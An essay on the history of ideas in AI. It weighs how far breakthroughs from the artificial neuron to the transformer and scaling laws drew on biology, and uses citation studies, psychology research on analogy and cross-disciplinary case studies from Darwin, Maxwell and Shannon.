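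Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, said they had used tools from physics to develop methods that are the foundation of today's machine learning. Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) credits neuroscience as well as the physics of atomic spins, which describes Hopfield's work better. The Academy is right about where the two men got their mathematics, but it overstates how much current systems rely on that mathematics, since developers train language models with backpropagation rather than Boltzmann machines.

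### Pictures from noise

Diffusion models owe more to physics, and a great deal of later work does depend on them. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and his colleagues at Stanford borrowed from non-equilibrium thermodynamics, which describes processes such as a drop of ink spreading through water. Their program gradually turns a training image into random noise:

xₜ = √(1 − β) · xₜ₋₁ + √β · noise

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and β is a small number. If β is 0.02, the original image's contribution shrinks to about 36% after 100 steps and under 1% after 500. A neural network learns to undo one step at a time. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the learned reverse steps. The thermodynamics matters because, when the steps are small enough, the reverse of each one has the same simple mathematical form as the forward step, which makes it manageable for the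 network to learn.

The first images were blurry. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon used statistics to develop a closely related method, training a network to estimate which small changes would make a noisy image more probable. The following year Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel connected the two approaches and produced sharp images, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion followed. Song and Ermon's work suggests that the method would have appeared within a few years without the 2015 paper. It is harder to argue that it would have appeared without physics, because Song and Ermon generated their images with a procedure based on the random motion of particles.

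### Attention and the transformer

The transformer grew out of a practical problem in machine translation. In 2014, translation networks processed a sentence word by word and compressed it into a single fixed-length list of numbers, from which a second network produced the translation. This worked badly for long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave the second network access to every word of the source sentence. Before producing each word of the translation, it scored all the source words, converted the scores into weights that added up to 1, and used the weighted average of the lists of numbers representing those words.

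Bahdanau and his colleagues described this as learning to "align" the two sentences, a term from older translation software. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau recalled thinking of his translation exercises at school, when his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper. Human behaviour therefore supplied some of the motivation, but through Bahdanau's memories of schoolwork rather than experiments on attention.

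Eight researchers at Google went further in 2017. Most translation networks were recurrent, which means that they fed their own previous state back in with each new word, so they had to process the words in order. The Google group removed the recurrence and kept the attention, mainly so that the computer could process all the words of a training sentence at once. For every word, the transformer computes a "query" q, a "key" k and a "value", each a list of numbers. The weight that word i gives to word j is

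e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ e^(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the lists, qᵢ·kⱼ multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the results, and the sum in the denominator covers all the words. Take "The dog dropped the ball because it was tired." If "it" has a score of 2 with "dog" and 0 with "ball", and the other words are left out, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The new representation of "it" then consists mostly of the value for "dog".

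In 2020, researchers in Linz, Austria, showed that this step is mathematically equivalent to recalling a memory in a modern Hopfield network. The inventors of the transformer had not used that connection, so this is another case of convergence.

### How unlike a brain is it?

The Transmitter's essay on the brain's "exclusive rights" describes several differences between the brain and a transformer. The brain keeps track of time and recent events through its own continuing activity. A transformer has no recurrent connections and no working memory of its own, so the program adds each new word to the input and runs the network again on the longer text. The program marks the order of the words by tagging each one with its position. The network also has no internal clock, so a chatbot asked to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada cannot do so unless it runs another program to measure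 the time. As mentioned earlier, the transformer's "attention" is also not what psychologists mean by the word.

Before 2017, recurrent networks looked like the most promising design for speech and language, partly because the brain has many recurrent connections, but resemblance to the brain was a poor guide to which design would succeed. AI researchers have since returned to recurrent designs, partly to save energy, though the essay notes that the new ones often have no clear parallel in neuroscience.

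A reasonable reply is that transformers still store what they have learned in the weights of connections between units, which the essay calls a foundational principle of neuroscience. Anyone who counts neural networks as a borrowing from biology has to count the transformer as a descendant. But AI had incorporated that principle by the late 1950s, and the recurrent networks that the transformer replaced used it too, so it can't explain the advance of 2017. It is also less distinctively biological than it sounds, because statisticians have stored what they learn from data in adjustable coefficients since the early nineteenth century.

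### Graphics processors and scaling laws

Neural networks also needed hardware, and much of it came from the video game industry. Graphics processors do thousands of simple calculations at once to draw a scene, and networks need the same kind of arithmetic. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two gaming cards for less than a week. Its error rate in an image recognition contest was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The basic design dated from the 1980s, and faster processors and far more data accounted for most of its improvement over earlier networks.

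Researchers then began to measure what size alone could achieve. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text, L, falls smoothly as the number of weights N increases, provided that data and computing power don't run short:

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI found that giving a language model ten times as many weights reduces its error by about 16%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They recommended roughly 20 tokens of text per weight, and their model with 70 billion weights outperformed an earlier one with 280 billion. Kaplan had been a theoretical physicist, and physicists are used to looking for power laws. But these scaling laws came from measurements of AI systems, so they are a clear example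 of a result from within the field. They gave companies a reason to spend heavily on larger models before anyone knew exactly what those models would be able to do.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal-difference learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programs won by searching huge numbers of positions, after researchers had spent years encoding what grandmasters understand. He gave similar examples from Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge helps at first, he wrote, but later holds progress back, while computing power keeps getting cheaper. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to benefit without limit from more computing power.

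If Sutton is right, the discipline an idea comes from matters less than whether the idea keeps improving with more computation, as backpropagation and the transformer both have. Sutton thought the contents of minds are too complicated to build in by hand, which is a reason not to copy the brain's details. His argument still allows for borrowing a general way of learning from animals, as he had partly done himself.

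His evidence is a handful of well-known successes, chosen after the fact. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people still design a great deal of what works, citing the shared filters built into convolutional networks. The transformer is also a human design. These examples are still consistent with a weaker version of the lesson, that researchers should build in few assumptions and choose ones that will still help when there is much more data and computing power.

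Sutton disagrees with the many people who took large language models as proof of the bitter lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models learn to imitate what people write, so they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. In his view they have no real goal and don't learn from the consequences of their actions as they go along. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Training with rewards partly addresses this criticism, because a model whose code has to pass a test does get feedback on what happens. But most of that training takes place before the model goes into use, and Sutton wants systems that never stop learning. He gave the squirrel as an example, and told Patel that if researchers understood one, they would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

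## How large is biology's share when it is counted?

Selective examples can support either side of an argument about biology's record, so the table lists sixteen breakthroughs from the history so far. An idea qualifies if it is part of how developers build today's leading AI systems, or is a standard method in another large area of computing. This rule leaves out clever ideas that little later work depends on, such as the two fly algorithms and Hopfield's network. Refinements of a listed method, such as dropout and experience replay, don't get their own rows. The dates are approximate and refer to the version that later work built on.

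| Date | Breakthrough | Source field | What computing took from biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Artificial neuron | Neurophysiology, logic | Specific mechanism |
| 1945 | Stored-program computer | Electronics, logic | Loose analogy |
| 1950s | Dynamic programming | Mathematics | Nothing |
| 1958 | Networks that learn their weights | Psychology | Loose analogy |
| 1960s | Object-oriented programming | Computing | Loose analogy |
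| 1975 | Genetic algorithm | Genetics | Specific mechanism |
| 1983 | Simulated annealing | Physics | Nothing |
| 1986 | Backpropagation | Control theory, numerical analysis | Motivation only |
| 1987 | Gossip protocols | Epidemiology, mathematics | Specific mechanism |
| 1988 | Temporal-difference learning | Animal psychology, control theory | Specific mechanism |
| 1989 | Convolutional network | Neurophysiology, engineering | Specific mechanism |
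| 2012 | Training networks on graphics processors | Computer graphics | Nothing |
| 2014 | Attention | AI research | Motivation only |
| 2015 | Diffusion models | Physics, statistics | Nothing |
| 2017 | Transformer | AI research | Nothing |
| 2020 | Scaling laws | AI research | Nothing |

Some of these grades are debatable. Backpropagation gets "motivation only" because Rumelhart's group wanted to model the mind, although the calculation is not based on how brains work. Attention gets the same grade because Bahdanau was thinking of how his own eyes moved between two texts.

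### One list, four answers

Biology's share depends mostly on the rule for counting it.

| What counts as coming from biology | Before 2000 | Since 2000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any inspiration, including inspiration inherited from earlier neural networks | 9 of 11 | 5 of 5 | 14 of 16 |
| Any inspiration for the new idea itself | 9 of 11 | 1 of 5 | 10 of 16 |
| A specific mechanism | 5 of 11 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 16 |
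| A specific mechanism that would have taken decades longer without biology | At most 2 of 11 | 0 of 5 | At most 2 of 16 |

Only the loosest rule comes close to supporting the claim by Zador and colleagues that AI's major leaps all began in neuroscience. Under that rule, scaling laws count as a success for biology because they describe neural networks, which began with McCulloch and Pitts. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) takes a similarly broad view when it describes machine learning as inspired "in many ways" by the brain's architecture, starting with the perceptron. This view is fair as a description of ancestry, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because it would count every future improvement to neural networks as a success for biology, even those made without drawing on brain research.

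The strictest rule counts an idea only if people would not have found it without biology. Someone would probably have found temporal-difference learning and gossip protocols at about the same time anyway, and convolutional networks some years later. That leaves the genetic algorithm, whose inventors all started from evolution, and perhaps the artificial neuron. Statisticians were doing much the same calculation as the neuron by the 1950s, but they had no obvious reason to connect thousands of such units into a network.

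The counts also depend on whether biology includes psychology. If it doesn't, temporal-difference learning drops out and the count of specific mechanisms falls from five to four. The count of any inspiration falls from ten to seven, because it loses backpropagation and attention as well.

Under three of the four rules, biology's share is much lower after 2000, but with so few cases this could be luck. If the five specific mechanisms were placed at random among the sixteen rows, all five would land before 2000 about 11% of the time. The count of cases with any biological inspiration fell from 9 of 11 to 1 of 5. A fall that large would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, but this count depends more on the stories inventors happened to tell.

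An explanation more favorable to biology is that the fall may reflect how long its ideas take to influence computing. Hubel and Wiesel published their scheme for complex cells in 1962, Le Cun's group trained its network in 1989, and convolutional networks won the image recognition contest in 2012. If fifty years is a normal delay, the neuroscience of the 1990s has hardly had time to matter. But the transformer followed the first paper on attention by only three years, so a field that builds on its own results may keep making breakthroughs before biology can supply them.

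### What the list leaves out

The list favours biology because it starts from the cases people cite when they argue about biology. Many other breakthroughs in computing never come up in this debate. Adding five of them (compilers, error-correcting codes, the fast Fourier transform, the relational database and public-key cryptography) lowers the share with a specific biological mechanism from 5 of 16 to 5 of 21, and the share with any biological inspiration from 10 of 16 to 10 of 21. Adding more such breakthroughs would lower both shares further.

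Many of the ideas also came from more than one field. The artificial neuron draws equally on logic and biology, and temporal-difference learning owes as much to control theory as to studies of learning in rabbits. If the source fields in the table share the credit for each idea equally, biology's part in the five specific mechanisms is equivalent to three breakthroughs, or 19% of the total. An equal split is arbitrary, but so is giving one field all the credit. Van Trijp, in *History of Ideas in the Science of AI*, objects to telling the field's history as a series of breakthroughs at all. He describes research threads that recombine, change their meaning and sometimes fade from view.

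The most serious omission is the failed attempts. A funder needs to know how often borrowing from biology succeeds, and a list of successes can't show that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers had tried 500 ideas from biology and 200 from elsewhere to get the sixteen breakthroughs. Biology's five successes would give it a success rate of 1%, against 5.5% for the other eleven. If the numbers of attempts were reversed, biology would be slightly ahead, with 2.5% against 2.2%. Nobody has counted the attempts. The immune-system detectors that could not cope with real network traffic and the dozens of methods named after animals suggest that biology's failures are numerous, but engineers and mathematicians have had many forgotten failures too.

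### What a citation can show

Counting citations avoids some of these problems. A researcher can take hundreds of thousands of papers, including the forgotten ones, and measure how often those in one field refer to those in another without judging which ones were important. But a citation records only that an author chose to mention a work. Three papers from this history show how far that can be from where an idea came from:

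- Von Neumann's EDVAC report cites only McCulloch and Pitts, so a citation count would trace the modern computer entirely to a theory of neurons. Most of the design came from electronics.
- McCulloch and Pitts cite only books on logic, although part of their model came from physiology.
- Le Cun's 1989 paper on handwritten digits cites no physiology, although part of its design goes back to the cat experiments.

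A citation count would therefore give biology too much credit for the computer and too little for the other two, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. People also stop citing very successful ideas because everybody knows them. Hardly anyone who trains a neural network today cites a source for the artificial neuron. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", and it affects old concepts more than new software, which users are often asked to cite.

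Citations are better evidence of what researchers are reading and using now. If AI researchers were getting many of their ideas from current neuroscience, they would probably cite it often.

### Whom AI researchers cite

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) follows AI papers from 1950 onwards using Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications. Early AI papers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while later ones cited mathematics and computer science most. Geography and art are surprising, and may partly reflect how the database sorts papers into fields. The summary *evolution of AI*, on co-author Iyad Rahwan's website, also lists a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science", the fields that produced the perceptron and much of reinforcement learning.

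This matches the fall in the hand count. One explanation is that AI built up its own literature. In 1960 there was very little AI research to cite, so researchers had to cite other fields. As a field accumulates its own results, the share of its references that go to other fields tends to shrink, even if it borrows as much as ever. Frank's *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* reports that industrial laboratories were also overtaking universities as the field's hubs, and that scientific impact within the field was becoming less diverse. All of this evidence comes from the field's first six decades, before ChatGPT and the growth that followed, so it is weak evidence of whom AI researchers cite in 2026.

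### Tools one way, old concepts the other

In October 2026, Duarte published a newer analysis in The Transmitter of citations between neuroscience and AI in both directions. He found that the connection is real and "gaining momentum", but narrow. Most of what neuroscientists take from AI is tools, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. Zador and colleagues give neuroscience far more credit for AI's past than Duarte does, but their abstract similarly describes the two fields as now "only loosely interconnected".

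The finding about classical concepts is the one relevant to the forecast. It fits the table, where every specific mechanism dates from before 1990. If AI researchers mostly draw on ideas that were already in the textbooks, new brain recordings have not been their main source of biological ideas lately. But "much" is weaker than "most", so newer neuroscience may also have contributed. Some references to classical concepts are probably also ceremonial, since an author can open a paper with a sentence about Hebb without having used his ideas.

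A tool can be very useful to neuroscientists even if it reveals nothing about how brains work. Anthony Zador's essay on NeuroAI in The Transmitter gives the example of DeepLabCut, a program that tracks animals' movements in video. He considers this no different in kind from using AI to study protein folding. Figures from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory imply that roughly 17,000 English-language articles combined AI and neuroscience between 2019 and 2024. India contributed the most, with 3,993, ahead of the United States with 2,868 and China with 2,839. Many of these articles use software to sort brain scans, so the total is a poor measure of how much the two fields learn from each other.

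### How far AI travels within neuroscience

AI tools also tend to stay within the research areas that adopt them. In *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, Fontaine (2025) collected 855,691 papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2020. About 3% had AI terms in the title or abstract. He used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, then placed the papers on a flat map where those with similar wording are close together.

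The AI papers were spread unevenly across the nine regions he identified. One region, on brain networks and disorders such as epilepsy and schizophrenia, had 36% of these papers. A much smaller region, on the mathematics of neural networks, had another 22.5%.

Fontaine then measured how far each paper's influence reached:

spread = √(average of d²) / d_max

Here d is the distance on the map from the paper to each paper that cites it, and d_max is the distance to the farthest paper on the map. Suppose d_max is 10 and three papers cite the paper, at distances of 1, 1 and 4. The average of the squares is 6, so the spread is about 0.24. If the distances were 4, 5 and 7, the spread would be about 0.55.

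Since the 1990s, AI papers have generally been cited across a narrower range of the field than other neuroscience papers. They can still be cited often, since a paper can get thousands of citations from one part of the field. According to The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025), the most-cited papers in neuroscience reflect the surge in AI research.

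AI papers briefly spread more widely than the others in 1976 and again in 1989. The second peak came just after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation, when neural networks were attracting attention as a theory of the mind. The spread fell sharply between 2014 and 2016, when deep learning was fast becoming popular as a tool. Two peaks are weak evidence, but they suggest that theories spread more widely across neuroscience than software does.

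Fontaine also mapped which terms appear together in papers, and found that AI terms had moved from the centre of these networks towards the edge in nearly every region. In the region on the mathematics of neural networks, their average centrality fell from 1 (the very core) in 1983 to 0.34 in 2020. Newly coined terms may explain part of this fall, because they have few links at first and pull the average down.

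Fontaine's data include only neuroscience journals, but AI researchers publish their main results at conferences. A neuroscientist who uses a new kind of network and cites the original conference paper therefore adds nothing to the measured spread of AI. He also assumes the usual history, naming neuroscience as one of the main fields AI came from, so his results can't be evidence for it.

### Two replies to Duarte

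The Transmitter published two commentaries on Duarte's analysis. One argues that the rising number of brain-inspired AI papers gives neuroscience a substantial footprint in the field, whatever their share. Suppose that 1,000 of 20,000 AI papers a year drew on neuroscience at first, and 3,000 of 150,000 did later. The number would have tripled while the share fell from 5% to 2%. The share is the better guide to whether the next breakthrough is more likely to come from biology than from elsewhere. But the number matters to whether biology will produce a breakthrough at all, because each paper is another attempt.

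The same commentary points out that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. A parallel is weaker evidence of biology's influence than a borrowing, because the two fields may have converged on the same idea, as they did with dopamine.

The other commentary argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and proposes following the people who carried ideas between the fields. Some influences would be hard to see in the reference lists of current AI papers. McClelland's background in sensory physiology, for example, influenced the networks he built with Rumelhart, and Klopf's hypothesis about neurons brought Barto and Sutton to reinforcement learning. But researchers also use ideas from outside their own fields. Rumelhart was a psychologist, but he derived backpropagation with calculus. Counting people would also give more credit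 to physics, since Hopfield and Kaplan both trained as physicists.

Following people can also produce numbers, although the commentary concedes that it is less quantitative. The Transmitter's *Tracing neuroscience's family tree to track its growth* used Neurotree, a database of academic family trees, to estimate how strongly new neuroscience PhDs are connected to other disciplines. It found that the influence of mathematics and physics has grown since 1970 to 1985. This agrees with Gershman's view that neuroscientists import many of their theories. A similar family tree for AI researchers could show how many of them trained with neuroscientists, but not which ideas they learned from them.

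## How does an idea move from one field to another?

Researchers who borrow an idea from another field often start with an analogy. In her 1963 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher Mary Hesse divided an analogy between two things into three parts. The positive analogy is their known similarities, the negative analogy is their known differences, and the neutral analogy is whatever nobody has checked yet. Research depends on the neutral part. In a passage in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, Hesse wrote that one of an analogy's main functions is "to suggest extensions of the theory".

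In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner asks which features people carry from one subject to another. She distinguishes attributes, which describe one object, from relations, which connect two or more. Her theory is that people drop the attributes and try to keep the relations, especially those that belong to a connected system of causes. Her main example compares the solar system with the atom. Ernest Rutherford had concluded in 1911 that the atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus.

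| Feature of the solar system | Hesse's part, as of 1911 | Gentner's type | Do people carry it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | Negative | Attribute | No |
| The sun is hotter than the planets | Negative | Isolated relation | No |
| The sun attracts the planets | Positive | Relation within a system | Yes |
| The sun is heavier than the planets | Positive | Relation within a system | Yes |
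| A planet can orbit at any distance | Neutral | Relation within a system | Yes, but wrongly |

"Heavier than" and "hotter than" are similar relations, but only mass affects the orbits. Two bodies pull on each other equally hard, so the lighter one accelerates more. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so the electron does nearly all the moving. Temperature plays no part in this explanation, so people leave it out of the analogy. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults tend to interpret analogies this way.

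The last row shows where the analogy failed. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that electrons can occupy only certain orbits. Gentner's theory describes which conclusions people draw from an analogy, and those conclusions can be false. According to the website Science Education Research, more students in one study thought that gravity holds an atom's electrons in place than thought that an electrical force does.

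Gentner's theory partly resolves Gershman's objection that brain recordings contain too much detail, because engineers can keep only the details that a causal explanation depends on. But somebody has to propose that explanation first, as Hubel and Wiesel did with the one Fukushima used.

### The general and the tumour

An analogy helps only if somebody notices it. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weak rays would not harm the tumour. The best solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 8% of students found it without help.

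Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads. When the experimenters suggested using the story, 76% of the students solved the medical problem.

Gick and Holyoak then tested whether students would use the general's story without being told that it might help. Students memorised three stories, including the general's, for what they thought was a memory test. Eleven of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help found the solution, compared with three of the 15 who were not told. Two of those three gave only a partial solution and said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well. In another experiment, students read only the general's story, and 43% solved the problem before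 getting a hint and 76% had solved it by the end. According to Pedone (2001), which summarises these and some later experiments, about 30% of people used the story without a hint, and roughly another 50% used it after one.

It might help to be stuck on a problem already. Gick and Holyoak found no such benefit when they let students attempt the puzzle before reading the story, but Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people used relevant clues without prompting when they met them after failing to solve a problem. According to Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), early studies found that people recall cases that are similar on the surface more readily than cases with the same structure, although other researchers later disputed this.

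Reading the story about the general also made students less likely to suggest other solutions. Among those who hadn't read it, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had. A good analogy can therefore make people overlook other approaches, much as the all-or-none neuron discouraged some researchers from considering smooth units.

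### What scientists compare in the laboratory

Working scientists know far more than these students, and they use analogies constantly. *How scientists think* describes a year Dunbar spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories. He counted 99 analogies at 16 of their meetings. Forty were to the same organism, 57 were to a different organism, and only two came from outside biology. One of those two compared a chance result to a monkey typing Shakespeare. The scientists used both to explain a point to colleagues, and neither led to a hypothesis.

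When Dunbar interviewed the scientists afterwards, they rarely remembered the analogies they had used, so ordinary comparisons tend to disappear from the record, while striking ones make good stories. Dunbar cites historians who doubt that the solar system played any part in Rutherford's discovery. The same doubt applies to the stories computer scientists tell about cells, brains and Freud.

His sample was limited to four laboratories in one discipline, and 16 meetings are too few to expect to see something as rare as the invention of the neocognitron. But his results suggest that researchers make most of their day-to-day progress by borrowing ideas from closely related work.

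The researchers also used a database to find similarities they would otherwise have had to notice themselves. For 31 of the 57 comparisons with other organisms, they typed in a gene's sequence and the database returned similar genes. If biologists already knew what one of those genes did, the researchers could guess that theirs did the same.

### Too many pairs to test

Even a researcher who noticed every possible connection between ideas could not follow them all up. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, and every pair that works produces a new idea that can be combined with others.

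*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on this model, starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of new pairs work. Rounding down each time gives:

| Round | Ideas available | New pairs to test | Pairs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
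| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | Too many to test |

If each test cost $1 million, the entire output of the US economy in 2020 would have paid for 21 million tests. The sixth round would need less than a tenth of that number, and the seventh would need more than seven times that number. From then on, progress depends on how many pairs people can test, and having more ideas makes no difference.

The economist George Akerlof is said to have objected that most combinations must be like "chicken ice cream". *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) recounts this objection and cites evidence that combinations matter in practice. The share of US patents based on a new combination of technologies rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades.

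Weitzman's model weakens the argument for biology. Living things may well contain many principles that engineers have not used, but more ideas are worth little if engineers already have more than they can test. Supporters of biological inspiration can reasonably reply that evolution has already done some of the testing, since a mechanism that survives in an animal at least works for that animal. It may still fail in a computer, which has different parts and different problems, so evolution's testing gives engineers an advantage, but it is hard to measure how much.

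### Four ideas that crossed over

Charles Darwin had spent over a year filling notebooks on how species change when he read Thomas Malthus's essay on population in September 1838. Malthus, an economist, argued that a human population doubles every 25 years if nothing checks it, while the food supply grows much more slowly. At that rate a population would become about a million times larger in 500 years. By his own later account, Darwin knew that breeders change animals by choosing the parents, but could not see how selection worked in nature. He adopted Malthus's arithmetic without his conclusions about social reform, and realized from it that far more young are born than can survive, so those with useful differences are more likely to survive.

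Historians disagree about how close Darwin was to natural selection before he read Malthus. However, Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at the idea separately, also credited Malthus's book, which is unusually good evidence that the book mattered.

James Clerk Maxwell's case started with a different borrowing. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet had taken the bell curve, which astronomers used for errors of measurement, and applied it to people, for example to the chest sizes of Scottish soldiers. Maxwell seems to have learned of this in 1850 from a review by the astronomer John Herschel. Ten years later he wanted to describe a gas whose molecules move at many different speeds. He assumed that a molecule's velocity in one direction says nothing about its velocity in the other two, and that no direction is special. If x, y and z are the velocities in the three directions, then

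f(x) · f(y) · f(z) = g(x² + y² + z²)

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so a curve of the form f(x) = C · e^(−x²/a²) satisfies this equation. This is the bell curve, the only smooth solution whose probabilities can add up to 1. Herschel had used almost the same argument for a ball dropped at a target. Maxwell's 1860 paper does not cite him, so historians infer the influence mainly from this resemblance. In 1873 Maxwell compared the physicists' method to the statisticians' method.

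Claude Shannon's 1937 master's thesis has the neatest mapping of the four. It showed that switching circuits follow the rules of logic. Shannon had studied both mathematics and electrical engineering, and came across George Boole's algebra of logic in a philosophy course. At MIT he worked on a mechanical computer controlled by about a hundred relays, which are electrically operated switches. Engineers at the time designed relay circuits largely by intuition.

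In modern notation, 1 stands for a closed switch and 0 for an open one. Two switches in a row behave like "and", written as multiplication, and two side by side behave like "or", written as addition. Suppose a lamp should light if A and B are closed, or if A and C are. Then

AB + AC = A(B + C)

The circuit on the right needs three contacts instead of the four on the left, a saving an engineer can find with algebra before building anything. Akira Nakashima in Japan and Victor Shestakov in Moscow developed similar theories in the 1930s, so engineers would have had the method even without Shannon.

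Shannon then tried something similar in biology. *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987) notes that his doctoral thesis was on the mathematics of genes and heredity. He devised an algebra for calculating how combinations of genes spread through a population. The algebra was as exact as his work on circuits, but he knew almost no genetics when he began, geneticists were not looking for such a tool, and he soon left the subject. He did not publish the thesis at the time, and it had hardly any influence.

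The physicists who went into molecular biology stayed longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* (2005) describes the field as the study of large molecules and their mechanisms in living things, including how genes copy themselves and mutate. Max Delbrück, a theoretical physicist, turned to biology in the 1930s, partly because of a lecture by Bohr. He hoped that studying genes would reveal new laws of physics. It didn't, but his mathematics proved useful.

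In 1943 he and the biologist Salvador Luria asked how bacteria become resistant to a virus. If the virus triggers resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, so similar cultures should have similar numbers of survivors. If the mutations happen before the virus arrives, an early mutation leaves a large family of resistant descendants, and a few cultures should have far more survivors than the rest. The results matched the second prediction, with no survivors or only a handful in many cultures and more than a hundred in a few. Luria recalled getting the idea from a slot machine, which usually pays nothing and occasionally pays a jackpot. If he remembered correctly, distant analogies do sometimes lead to hypotheses.

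Other physicists brought different tools to biology. Francis Crick, for example, had helped work out the X-ray pattern a helix produces before he and James Watson built their model of DNA.

In each of these cases, people took mathematics or a method precise enough to be proved wrong and applied it to a problem the receiving field already had. Somebody also knew both fields well enough to connect them, although Darwin needed only one book. These are famous successes, so they cannot prove that the same conditions usually lead to success. Shannon, by contrast, applied the same kind of mathematics to genetics without a problem that geneticists wanted solved. Temporal-difference learning fits the pattern well, since Sutton and Barto knew an exact rule from animal psychology and had an engineering problem to use it on. Most optimisation methods named after animals lack such a rule.

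Biology received ideas in two of the four cases and supplied none. Four chosen cases cannot show which way ideas usually move between fields, but exact mathematics is easier to use in a new field than a description of a cell. This may help explain why physics and mathematics have supplied ideas to so many fields.

### Shannon's warning

Information theory, which Shannon published in 1948, became fashionable enough to show what happens when people borrow mainly the words. The theory measures the uncertainty of a source of messages:

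H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible message. A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits. The formula requires probabilities and does not depend on what the messages mean, but the word "information" sounds relevant to almost everything. *Fortune* ran a feature on the theory in 1953. According to *TMI*, a biographical chapter about Shannon, mentioning information theory was often a quick way to get research funding. In 1955 the chairman of the engineers' information theory group asked whether the group should extend its interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

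Shannon replied in 1956 with a one-page note called "The Bandwagon". He thought that many of the theory's concepts would be useful elsewhere and that some results were already promising. But he wrote that applying them would take slow work with hypotheses and experiments, and was not "a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". He also warned that the theory's popularity could collapse overnight once people realised that a few exciting words did not solve their problems.

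Shannon's complaint also applies when computer scientists borrow from biology. Someone who calls a program "immune" or "neural" has borrowed a word, but still has to show that the mechanism behind it does something useful.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that a useful connection could go unnoticed in published papers. Raynaud's disease restricts the blood supply to the fingers and toes, especially in the cold. Papers on the disease reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick, that their platelets clumped together and that their blood vessels narrowed too readily. Other papers reported that fish oil thins the blood, reduces clumping and relaxes blood vessels. Swanson searched databases and found that the two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. He suggested that fish oil might help people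 with Raynaud's.

Swanson reasoned that if one set of papers connects A with B, and another connects B with C, then A and C may be connected even though no paper mentions both. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, but it did not help the others. Swanson had used the same reasoning in 1988 to connect magnesium deficiency with migraine. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that lists the terms two sets of papers share for a person to judge.

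The search runs into Weitzman's problem. If a disease is linked to 200 intermediate terms, and each of those to 200 substances, there are up to 40,000 candidates. Much of the later work has therefore gone into ranking them. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had a program learn from the wording of 3.3 million scientific abstracts and pick out materials that might turn heat into electricity. When the program used only older abstracts, its top choices were about eight times as likely as randomly chosen unstudied materials to be studied for that purpose within five years. This shows that the program could predict what researchers would try, but not that it could find what they would have missed.

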